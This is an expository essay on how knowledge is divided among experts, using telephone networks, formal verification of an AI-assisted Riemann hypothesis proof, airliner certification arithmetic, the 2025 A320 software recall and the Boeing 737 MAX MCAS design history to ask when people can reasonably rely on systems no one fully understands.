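# Knowledge divided among experts, and reliance on systems no single person understands

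## What it means to understand a system, and the argument from aircraft to AI

Large technical systems and many results in science and mathematics depend on the knowledge of many people, none of whom has all of it. Philosophers study this division of knowledge in social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge about what people learn from and through one another. Engineers encounter it whenever something breaks and they have to find the person who knows the broken part. It has drawn new attention because AI systems now write programs and mathematical proofs that nobody has read through.

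In *Designing Engineers* (1994), Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, asks whether anyone knows how their telephone works. He recalls a conference on technological literacy where a sociologist reported that, according to his questionnaires, fewer than 20 percent of people do. The sociologist concluded that the United States was a nation of technological illiterates. Bucciarelli wondered anxiously whether he himself knew how his telephone worked. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Nobody knows how the whole system works* reprints the passage.

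He could dial a number. He could also picture the physics of the device, in which a diaphragm vibrates with the speaker's voice and moves a coil back and forth in a magnetic field, and he supposed the sociologist meant this. But did the sociologist know how the network routes a long-distance call, or how its algorithms suppress echo? Did he know how rival companies share the network, what repair crews do when they climb a pole, or how the companies raise capital and what regulators require of them?

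"Knowing how it works" therefore has levels (use, physics, routing, maintenance, finance), and competence at one gives little help at the next. A repairer who can trace a cable fault may know nothing about echo suppression, and the designer of the echo suppressor may never have repaired a line. The sociologist's figure applied to only one level, and the figure for all of them together is probably zero.

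The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, describes an old book that explains the telephone completely, from Bell's original through the magnets and cross-sections of successive improved models. Nobody would expect such a book about a mobile phone. Even specialists struggled to understand the later telephone network. A reader of the Surfing Complexity post recalls joining a team in 1977 to program an all-digital telephone exchange. The team expected to lay out a century of telephone engineering in a few clean layers of code, but failed. Its managers borrowed a veteran engineer named George, and programmers came to his office all day to ask how one piece of equipment would respond to a certain signal from another. George thought about it or checked his binders, and the programmers put his answer into the code.

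### Knowing that something is so, and understanding why

A person who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why or when it will stop. To understand something is to be able to explain why it works or holds, and to say what would change if a part of it changed. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) takes from this literature, is a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen before and predict which changes to one part will affect the others. A driver may know that the car starts when the key turns, but the mechanic can also say what would stop it from starting.

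Philosophers disagree over whether this ability amounts to anything beyond ordinary knowledge. Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt hold that people who grasp how things connect can do something others cannot, such as draw new inferences or handle a new case. Kareem Khalifa replies that these are the everyday abilities scientists use whenever they test one explanation against another. Both sides can accept the mechanic as an example, and their dispute matters less here than the psychological finding that people tend to overrate their own understanding. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, many people think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. If the sociologist's questionnaire relied on people's own judgments of what they understood, even his figure of 20 percent may be too high.

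Understanding also comes in degrees. A physician may understand what a scanner shows and why a tumour appears bright on the image without being able to derive the physics the scanner depends on.

### Relying on what other people know

Testimony is what one learns by being told. A traveller who hears from a friend that the next train arrives at 4:15 now knows when it arrives. Understanding is harder to pass on. The classicist Myles Burnyeat argued that a speaker who expresses understanding does not thereby give it to the hearer, and a teacher can explain diabetes correctly to a class that still does not understand it. Others think he overstated the contrast. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Stephen Grimm among others, a hearer with the right background can take in an explanation much as he takes in a fact. A colleague who arrives late and says "traffic"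 has conveyed why she is late, because everyone knows enough about traffic to understand her. Far fewer people know enough about metal fatigue to understand an engineer's one-line explanation in the same way.

Epistemic dependence means believing something for reasons that someone else has but the believer lacks. A passenger who believes the wing will hold in rough air relies on reasons that a structural engineer could give but the passenger could not. Experts depend on one another in the same way. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, that mathematicians routinely use theorems they could not trace back to the axioms. They have some intuition for why such a theorem is true, and they know where to look or know someone who can trace it.

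A process is opaque when the people who use it cannot follow steps that matter to its result. Tao's example was a theorem that rests on a computer's check of a million cases, which a person could in principle repeat by hand but nobody has the time to. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) distinguishes this from the opacity of large language models. Each step in the older computer proofs is clear, and the only difficulty is how many steps there are. A language model computes its answer using a vast quantity of numbers set in training, and no one can say what most of them stand for. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign against building superhuman AI, makes the contrast with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It claims that Deep Blue's engineers could have stated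 the entire meaning of every number in the program. Even so, the program made far too many calculations in any one game for a person to repeat.

Understanding is divided when each part of a system has someone who understands it, but nobody understands the whole. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives the example of a paper with twenty authors who each understand their own bit, "And that's fine." This arrangement works because of the interface, the stated terms on which one part interacts with another. A mathematician writing one section can use a colleague's lemma from the next without knowing how it was proved.

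Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, think that a group as a whole can understand a system, because each member's grasp supports the others'. But they adopt a warning from earlier work that talk of a group's understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything. They therefore require that people in the group, between them, understand the pieces, and that the group remain able to check and contest the whole.

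### Who grasps what: three situations

These terms distinguish three situations that people often group together when they say that we use things "nobody understands".

*Radar Love*, an engineer's account of an emergency repair, describes a computer on which one instruction stopped working shortly before a demonstration. Using the front-panel switches, the engineer inserted a jump at the start of the faulty instruction, which sent the machine to memory he knew was sound. There he entered replacement code by hand, in ones and zeroes, followed by a second jump back. He finished about ten minutes before the demonstration. The repair was possible, he writes, because one person could hold the whole system in his head.

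The "whole" here is the machine as a programmer sees it. Going by Bucciarelli's levels, the metallurgy of its chips would be a separate matter. With that qualification, many things belong in this category, including the early telephone and simpler steel bridges, whose designers can work out the stress in every member.

Most modern technology relies on divided understanding, in which every part of a system is understood by someone but no one understands the whole. According to EE World's report on the views of the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman, no one person can understand the control systems of a single jetliner. Arbesman advises approaching such systems as a biologist approaches an ecosystem, without hoping for the complete model that a physicist would want. Tao likewise observes that no one could mine and refine the metals for a smartphone, build its hardware and write its software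 alone.

Tao has also organised mathematics in this way. To check a recent result in combinatorics, he and more than twenty others broke the proof into small steps and wrote each as a formal proof in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every line. Tao did not read the contributions line by line, and some contributors understood only their own small piece. When work is divided like this, someone can answer a question about any one part, but there may be nobody who can explain how two parts affect each other unless someone has specifically studied it.

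**The system has a part that nobody understands but people have tested.** The familiar examples come from medicine. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and that they still prescribe lithium without one. Clinical trials show that a drug works, and roughly how often, without necessarily showing why.

A much newer case comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports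 that, according to Alpöge, a printed copy would be far too long for any human to check. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the result the next day.

Lean has had bugs, like any software, so it matters that more than one program checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a separate run at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and a second checker, written independently of Lean's own, checked nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no errors.

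The proof is thus a verified result, meaning that people have checked its correctness by an accepted method, whether or not anyone can explain it. At the time nobody could fully explain it. Alpöge admitted that he did not yet follow all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, thought the proof exceedingly likely to be correct but said that no human understood it yet. But by 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide, written with the help of AI models, which traced the hypothesis back to thirteen simpler-looking statements without proving any of them outright.

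Unlike a clinical trial, which covers only a sample of patients, so that the next patient may be an exception, a proof checker covers every step of a proof. But it checks only the statement that someone typed in, and a person still has to judge whether that statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on pure mathematics after AI, describes this judgment as one of the hardest parts of the subject and argues that no certificate can contain it. Rubinstein's record therefore includes an explanation of why the Lean statements have the intended meaning.

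Systems can also move from one situation to another. Someone may eventually explain how a drug works or make sense of a long proof, which closes a gap in understanding. A new gap can open when the only person who understood a part retires.

### The argument in outline

Tao's 2024 interview contains an early form of an argument that has since become common. He compared a large proof to a smartphone, then said that one person does not need to check everything and that he was content to let computers do the checking. (A forum thread, *Tao's Rule of Thumb (which applies very well to software)*, credits him with a stricter rule in 2026, that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if it has been formally verified.) The aircraft version of the argument runs as follows.

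1. No single person understands the whole of a modern airliner.
2. People rely on airliners all the same, and reasonably so, because engineers have tested the parts and the assembled machine, and because the machines have a good record.
3. So people can reasonably rely on something that no single person understands, provided that good enough tests stand behind it.
4. Tests at least as good stand behind some AI results, such as a proof that independent programs have checked step by step.
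5. Therefore people can reasonably accept those AI results, even where no one fully follows them.

The phrase "no single person understands" in the third step is ambiguous. It may mean that for each person there is some part that person does not understand, which is true of an airliner and compatible with every part being understood by someone. It may also mean that there is some part nobody understands, as was the case with the Riemann proof in November 2026. The first two steps support the third only on the first, weaker reading, but the conclusion needs the stronger one. A supporter of the argument can fill this gap by holding that the tests alone make reliance on an airliner reasonable, whether or not each part also has an engineer who could explain it.

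The main objection to the argument from aircraft to AI is that somebody understands each part of an aircraft and can explain it or fix it when it fails, while there may be no such person for an AI result. People who rely on that result would then have only tests to go on. Simon Wardley, a writer on technology strategy, has raised this objection to AI-written software, and Heidari and Mohseni raise it to AI-led science. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adds that people can partly reconstruct a human expert's reasoning even when the expert does not spell it out, but cannot do so with many AI systems.

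## An airliner: how thousands of specialists design and certify one machine

The case for relying on an airliner draws on the claims that each part has an engineer who understands it and that engineers have tested the parts and the assembled machine well enough. Pitch control is a good example for examining both claims. Pitch is the up or down angle of the aircraft's nose, and pilots change it by moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. On an Airbus A320, the pilot's sidestick sends an electrical signal to a computer instead of pulling a cable connected to the elevators. The computer calculates how far the elevators should move and commands the hydraulic actuators that move them.

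### From the whole aircraft to a line of code

Designers start with what the whole aircraft must do. For pitch, the pilots must be able to raise and lower the nose at every stage of flight, and the elevators must never move on their own in a way that could overload the structure. Systems engineers then decide which equipment will meet these requirements. On the A320, one of two Elevator Aileron Computers (ELACs) normally controls the elevators while the other is on standby. If both fail, computers of a different type, with different processors and separately written software, can take over. These differences make a single design mistake less likely to disable all the computers at once.

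Each computer then gets its own requirements. An ELAC has two channels that each calculate a command, so that the computer can compare the two results. A simplified requirement for its software might be that if the commands differ by more than a set angle for longer than a set time, the computer must transfer control to its partner. A programmer turns this into a few lines of code, including one that subtracts one command from the other and compares the difference with the set angle.

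The programmer gets the limit from other specialists. A structural engineer knows how much load the tail can bear, and a hydraulics engineer knows how fast the actuator moves. A flight-dynamics engineer uses both facts to work out how large an error the aircraft can tolerate, and for how long. The programmer receives only those two numbers. He can explain why the line of code is there and what would happen without it, but not why the tail would break at one load and hold at another, and the structural engineer who can explain that may never have seen the code.

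### Why the teams can work apart

The economist Herbert Simon gave a general account of such arrangements in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962). He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have a thousand parts. The first builds each watch in a single run, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. The second builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. If the chance of an interruption at each part is one in a hundred, the first watchmaker finishes only about four watches in 100,000 attempts, since 0.99 to the thousandth power is about 0.00004. The second completes about nine in ten of his small units, and when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

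Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the parts within each unit affect one another strongly but the units affect one another only weakly. Over a short period, each unit behaves almost as if the others were absent, so an engineer can study it alone. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, where temperatures even out quickly within a room but far more slowly between rooms.

In a 1972 paper, the computer scientist David Parnas examined where to draw the boundaries between the parts of a program. Programmers of the time usually divided a program into steps, such as reading the input, sorting it and printing it. Parnas compared this with a division in which each module hides one design decision that might later change, such as how the program stores text in memory. In the division by steps, every module used the storage format directly, so changing the format meant changing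 them all. When one module hid the format and the others could only get characters through it, programmers had to rewrite just that module. They could also work on the other modules without knowing the format.

An interface between aircraft parts works in the same way. The document that defines it lists each signal with its units, range and update rate, and describes how the sender marks a signal it detects as faulty. The team that programs the ELAC can then use airspeed data without knowing how the sensor's electronics produce it.

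But Simon's systems are only *nearly* decomposable, and the remaining influences between parts may not appear in any list of signals. In its guidance on airliner systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration tells manufacturers to consider vibration, leaking fluids, variations in electrical power, heat from nearby equipment and electromagnetic emissions. Manufacturers must also show that each piece of equipment, while working normally, does not interfere with any other.

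Engineers use integration testing to find such influences, and to find mismatches between parts that each meet their own specification. Before an aircraft flies, the manufacturer connects its real computers, hydraulics and actuators on a ground rig, often called an iron bird. Suppose a sensor takes 40 milliseconds to flag a bad reading, but the computer that receives the reading acts on it after 20. Both parts meet their specifications, but the combination is dangerous because the computer can act on a bad reading before it is flagged. Testing either part alone would probably miss this.

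Integration tests cover only the combinations that someone thinks to try. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 on Qantas Flight 72 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units had sent false spikes in its readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got past the flight computers' software, which reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down, according to *Single Event Upset* by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC. Australian investigators blamed a failure in the air-data unit combined with a limitation in the software that received its data.

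### What a manufacturer has to show

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must convince a regulator that the aircraft is safe. In the United States, the central rule for its systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR), which the FAA amended in 2024 (Federal Register). Engineers list the ways functions could fail, which the FAA calls failure conditions, and classify each by its effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The same classes determine how strictly developers must control the software under DO-178C, an industry standard.

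| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed rate per flight hour, roughly | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
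| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records in which operational and airframe causes produced about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures accounted for roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided that rate equally among them. The limit of one in a billion flight hours therefore applies to each condition separately.

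No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, even if its calculated rate is low. The FAA will not normally accept that a failure condition is "extremely improbable" if one failure could cause it. In its guidance, the FAA describes calculations as aids to engineering judgment that are generally insufficient alone because their inputs are uncertain.

Engineers often make the calculation with a fault tree. They put a feared event, such as the loss of all pitch control, at the top and work down through the failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities when any one of several failures would be enough, and multiply them when several must happen together, provided that the failures are independent. If two computers each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same one-hour flight is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion, which is ten times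 better than the target.

Now suppose that one failure in every thousand has a cause that disables both computers, such as a shared power fault or the same mistake in both programs. The chance of losing both this way is 1/100,000 × 1/1,000, or one in 100 million, which is ten times worse than the target of one in a billion. Multiplying the two computers' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently. Arithmetic can't establish that they do, so someone has to know both computers well enough to notice what they share.

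Hidden failures cause similar trouble. If the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 0.5 percent of the time. The chance that the main computer fails while the backup is already broken then rises to about one in 20 million per hour. Manufacturers must therefore eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and meet further limits on those that remain.

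### Tracing software to its purpose

None of this gives a failure rate for software, because code does not wear out. A mistake in it produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering conditions recur, and engineers rarely know how often that will happen. According to the FAA, an industry working group warned in 1998 that methods suited to simpler equipment might not adequately cover highly integrated systems. Manufacturers now add what the agency calls development assurance, which means they control and check how requirements and code are written to reduce mistakes in the finished system.

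DO-178C requires developers to be able to trace the software from requirements to code and back. An auditor can start with the aircraft's need to avoid dangerous elevator movements and follow it to the requirement that the ELAC compare its channels, then to a detailed software requirement, and then to the line of code and its tests. The auditor can also start with the line of code and look for the requirement behind it. If there isn't one, the developers have to remove the line or find the missing requirement.

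For software whose failure could be catastrophic, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the computer hands over control only when the difference is too large *and* has lasted too long, they need one pair of tests that differ only in the size and another that differ only in the duration. These tests check only whether the code meets its requirements, so if the flight-dynamics engineer chose an unsafe limit, the programmers can implement it correctly and pass every test.

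Certifying an airliner produces far more of this evidence than a regulator's staff could fully examine. The FAA therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers to judge, on its behalf, whether parts of a design comply with the rules. These engineers know the design better than an outsider could, but the company whose work they judge pays them. This arrangement came under scrutiny after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved the aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS. When the regulator finds an aircraft safe, it is therefore relying partly on reasons that the manufacturer's employees know and its own officials don't.

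### Three billion hours

Could testing alone show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours? Suppose that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). To find the highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, set this probability equal to 0.05. Then *rT* is the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3, and the upper bound on the rate is

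*r* ≈ 3/*T*.

A flight-test programme of 3,000 hours without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000 hours, which is a million times the target of one in a billion. Showing with the same confidence that the rate meets the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many. The design would have to stay unchanged throughout, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

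In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist of technology John Downer argues that even the most rigorous tests and models can leave errors that no one can detect. A test reproduces only some of the conditions of real flight, and engineers must judge which ones matter. In a bird-strike test, for example, they fire a bird into a running engine to represent all the birds that might hit it in service, and they have to choose the bird's size, speed and point of impact. Engineers who draw up a fault tree must also judge which failures are independent. By this reasoning, nobody should be able to build a machine as reliable as regulators require an airliner to be, let alone know that they had done so.

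Airliners nevertheless appear to be that reliable. In his *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of airline safety, Downer notes that there were 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, about one per million miles flown. At that rate, today's traffic would produce more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. He argues that airliners became safer because manufacturers change their designs cautiously, fly them in large numbers, investigate what goes wrong and apply the lessons to the next design. Confidence in a new airliner comes largely from its resemblance to older ones that have flown for millions of hours. A new kind of nuclear reactor, with only a few in operation, has no comparable record.

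A fleet of 12,000 aircraft, about the size of the A320 family's, flies 36 million hours a year if each aircraft flies the same 3,000 hours. One year without a catastrophic system failure would be enough to support the combined target of one failure in ten million hours, which requires 30 million failure-free hours. Supporting the target for one particular failure condition would take about 83 years. A service record can therefore show that a common airliner is very safe as a whole long before it can show that each line of the safety analysis is correct. This favours Downer's argument, since passengers care about the total risk.

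Concorde supports his argument as a contrasting case. It flew passengers for 24 years before its first fatal crash, in 2000, but only 14 of the aircraft ever entered airline service. Its clean record covered so few flights that one accident was enough to make its safety record poor.

The Boeing 777 fits Downer's account less well. It was the first Boeing airliner that pilots controlled mainly through computers, a considerable change of design, yet no passenger died in a 777 crash from its entry into service in 1995 until 2013. Downer could answer that Boeing kept much else the same and that Airbus had already flown computer-controlled airliners for years. But engineers cannot rely on service history alone, because to decide which earlier experience applies, they need to know what has changed and what the change could affect.

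The record also covers only aircraft built to the design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight because bolts that should have held it were missing. No one died, but Downer observes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the result would probably have been different if the seats beside the panel had been occupied.

### How a cockpit "remembers" its speeds

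Pilots deserve some of the credit for the record, and they too divide the work. In 1935 a Boeing bomber crashed at a US Army competition, killing two of the people aboard, and a newspaper judged it "too much airplane for one man to fly." *How Technology Can Evolve Without Overwhelming Our Brainpower* (Harrison, 2025) recounts that the Army responded with a checklist on an index card. Pilots then flew the model for 1.8 million miles without an accident.

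In "How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds" (1995), the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins asked how an airliner's crew keep track of the speeds they need as they prepare to land, during the busiest part of the flight. As the plane slows, the crew must extend flaps and slats from the wings so that it can keep flying safely. The speed at which they must take each step depends on the plane's weight, so it differs from flight to flight.

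On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 he described, the crew first determine the landing weight. One pilot finds the card for that weight in a booklet of printed speeds and places it where both can see it. Each pilot then moves small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of his airspeed dial to the speeds on the card, and the two compare their settings. During the approach, the pilot flying watches the needle come down towards a bug and calls for the next flap setting, without having to recall or even read a number.

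Hutchins concluded that a study of either pilot's memory would miss how the job gets done. The speeds are stored on the card, on the dials and in what the pilots tell each other, so he treated the whole cockpit as the thing that remembers. One can accept his description without using the word "remembers" for cards and plastic markers. But a pilot can read a speed without understanding it. The dial doesn't show why a heavier aircraft needs a higher speed, so a pilot who meets a situation outside the booklet has to rely on training. The checks can reveal that one pilot misplaced a bug, but if the crew began with the wrong weight, the card and all the bugs will show the same wrong speeds.

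### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial index of accident files. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. France's accident investigators, the BEA, report in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the drop lasted four or five seconds and that the aircraft was probably switching control from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other at the time.

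Four weeks later Airbus warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*). The problem came from combining the ELAC's hardware with a recent version of its software, L104. In the worst case, according to Airbus's account, reprinted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the elevator could move strongly enough to exceed what the structure could bear. The designers had been required to rule out that event. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next passenger flight.

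Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) how a software update could make an aircraft vulnerable to radiation. A high-energy particle that strikes a chip can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Designers expect this and do not try to prevent every flip. In one common arrangement, three channels make the same calculation, and the two that agree outvote the one with the error. Software can add further protection. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others.

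Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of this kind in the software. He calls this a guess. In its preliminary text, the NTSB reports only that Airbus had identified the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor, and the investigation was still open in May 2026. SIDC is more confident that a particle was to blame. It reports that Airbus ran the possible scenarios on a simulator fitted with real aircraft components and ruled out everything else. But SIDC doubts that the Sun was involved, since no burst of solar protons was under way that day, and thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely.

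Aviation engineers had long known about flipped bits, and both EASA and the FAA had published guidance on them. But they apparently failed to foresee what a flip could do to this version of the software. AeroMorning cites an Airbus document that presents L104 as a safety improvement, intended to reduce the risk that pilots lose control in flight. The work was also divided between companies. Thales makes the ELAC, but according to a contributor to the safety engineers' discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, it told Reuters that the function in question relied on software outside its responsibility. Nothing published so far shows that this division caused the mistake. But to see the danger in advance, an engineer needed to know about the chip, the new function and the elevator's effect on the structure, and each of those is a different specialist's subject.

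The repair was quick, though about 6,000 aircraft, or half the A320 fleet, needed it. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that for about two-thirds of them, reverting to the previous software would be enough. Airbus estimated three hours' work per aircraft, and by 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting, according to SIDC. The engineers could restore the earlier version without fully explaining the event first, because they knew which component had gone wrong and which version had flown without the problem.

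This is close to what Downer would recommend, because the older version had a track record and the new one did not. But the recall also raises a problem for his account, since L104 was a modest change to a long-established aircraft. Manufacturers need a way to tell when a change is small enough for the old record to still apply, and here they probably misjudged it.

### Components that learn from data

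Traceability assumes that people write the software line by line to meet stated requirements, but engineers produce a machine-learned component by training it. To build a camera system that finds the runway during an approach, for example, they collect many labelled images and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in a neural network until its answers match the labels. The requirement to find the runway can be traced to the network as a whole but not to any particular number in it, so an auditor cannot get a useful answer about what a given number is for.

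The usual tests of code also lose most of their value, because the program that runs a neural network mainly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a few images may be enough to run every line. The behaviour that could endanger an aircraft depends on the learned numbers. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that such behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts. The agency adds that a learned model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the training process.

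EASA examines the data and the training as well as the finished program, an approach its guidance calls learning assurance. The developer first states the conditions in which the system will operate. For the runway camera, these would include the weather, lighting, distances and types of runway. The developer then has to show that the images represent those conditions and are labelled correctly, and test the trained network on images not used in training. Further checks examine how the network handles unusual or slightly altered inputs, and whether it behaves the same once installed in the aircraft's computer. After approval, the operator watches for drift, a gradual change in the data that makes the original tests less relevant. EASA also asks for explanations suited to each user's needs, and warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role.

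The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system can act under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning from data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 it released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Because these are only proposals and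 guidance, airliner manufacturers do not yet have a settled way to certify a learned system that flies the aircraft without supervision.

As with other rare failures, showing by test that a trained network seldom fails takes a very large number of new images. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails to detect the runway in fewer than one image in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 test images without a miss. For one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion. The images must also be independent, so thousands of frames from one approach on a clear morning can't count as separate tests. Engineers can supplement tests of conventional software with a reason for every line of code, but they have far less to add to tests of a network. They can limit the harm by keeping the network out of functions whose failure would be catastrophic, or by having conventional software check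 its answer against another source, such as satellite navigation.

EASA treats AI tools used during development differently. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no approval. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, they must qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. An engineer could therefore let an AI model draft the code that compares the ELAC's two channels, and reviewers could trace each line to a requirement, as they would with a colleague's code. They could not do this with a neural network that calculated the elevator command itself, because it would have no such lines to review.

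## The Boeing 737 MAX: when the knowledge of separate teams was not joined

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017, after the FAA had certified it as a new version of an existing airliner. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading caused a function in the flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. Boeing employees had raised the weaknesses behind the crashes years earlier, but different people knew different parts of the problem, and those who approved the aircraft did not know all of it.

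### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the company believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737, which dates from 1967 and sits close to the ground. The engines of the previous model cleared the runway by only 17 inches, against 29 on Boeing's 757, so engineers had to mount the new ones further forward and higher.

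This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust now tended to raise the nose further, towards a stall. In a test manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, pilots pulling back on the control column also felt its resistance decrease, although FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

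MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail to which the elevators are hinged. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser, which they call trimming, so that the aircraft holds its pitch without constant pushing or pulling on the control column. When the angle of attack rose too high, MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose, which made the column feel firmer. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

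Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities later reviewed the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They considered this a new use of the stabiliser that the regulations had never accounted for, and a dangerous one, because a stabiliser far out of position can overpower the elevators and leave a pilot unable to raise the nose even with the column pulled all the way back.

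### How a mild function became a dangerous one

The first version of MCAS operated only at high speed. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that this version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when one sensor showed a high angle of attack while another showed the strong forces of a tight turn.

Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved extending MCAS to cover this. Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and the limit on its movement rose to 2.5 degrees per activation. Slow stalls do not involve the forces of a tight turn, so engineers also stopped requiring those forces for MCAS to activate. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was now enough to activate it. The aircraft had two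 such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the system as a major failure in normal flight and a hazardous one in rarer conditions near the edge of what the aircraft is meant to do. The limit for hazardous failures is about one in 10 million flight hours. Boeing's analysts assumed a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those rarer conditions when the system failed, which allowed the system to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the FAA's guidance provides the factor of one in 1,000 for choosing test flights, and that manufacturers do not normally use it this way. Neither rating triggered the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

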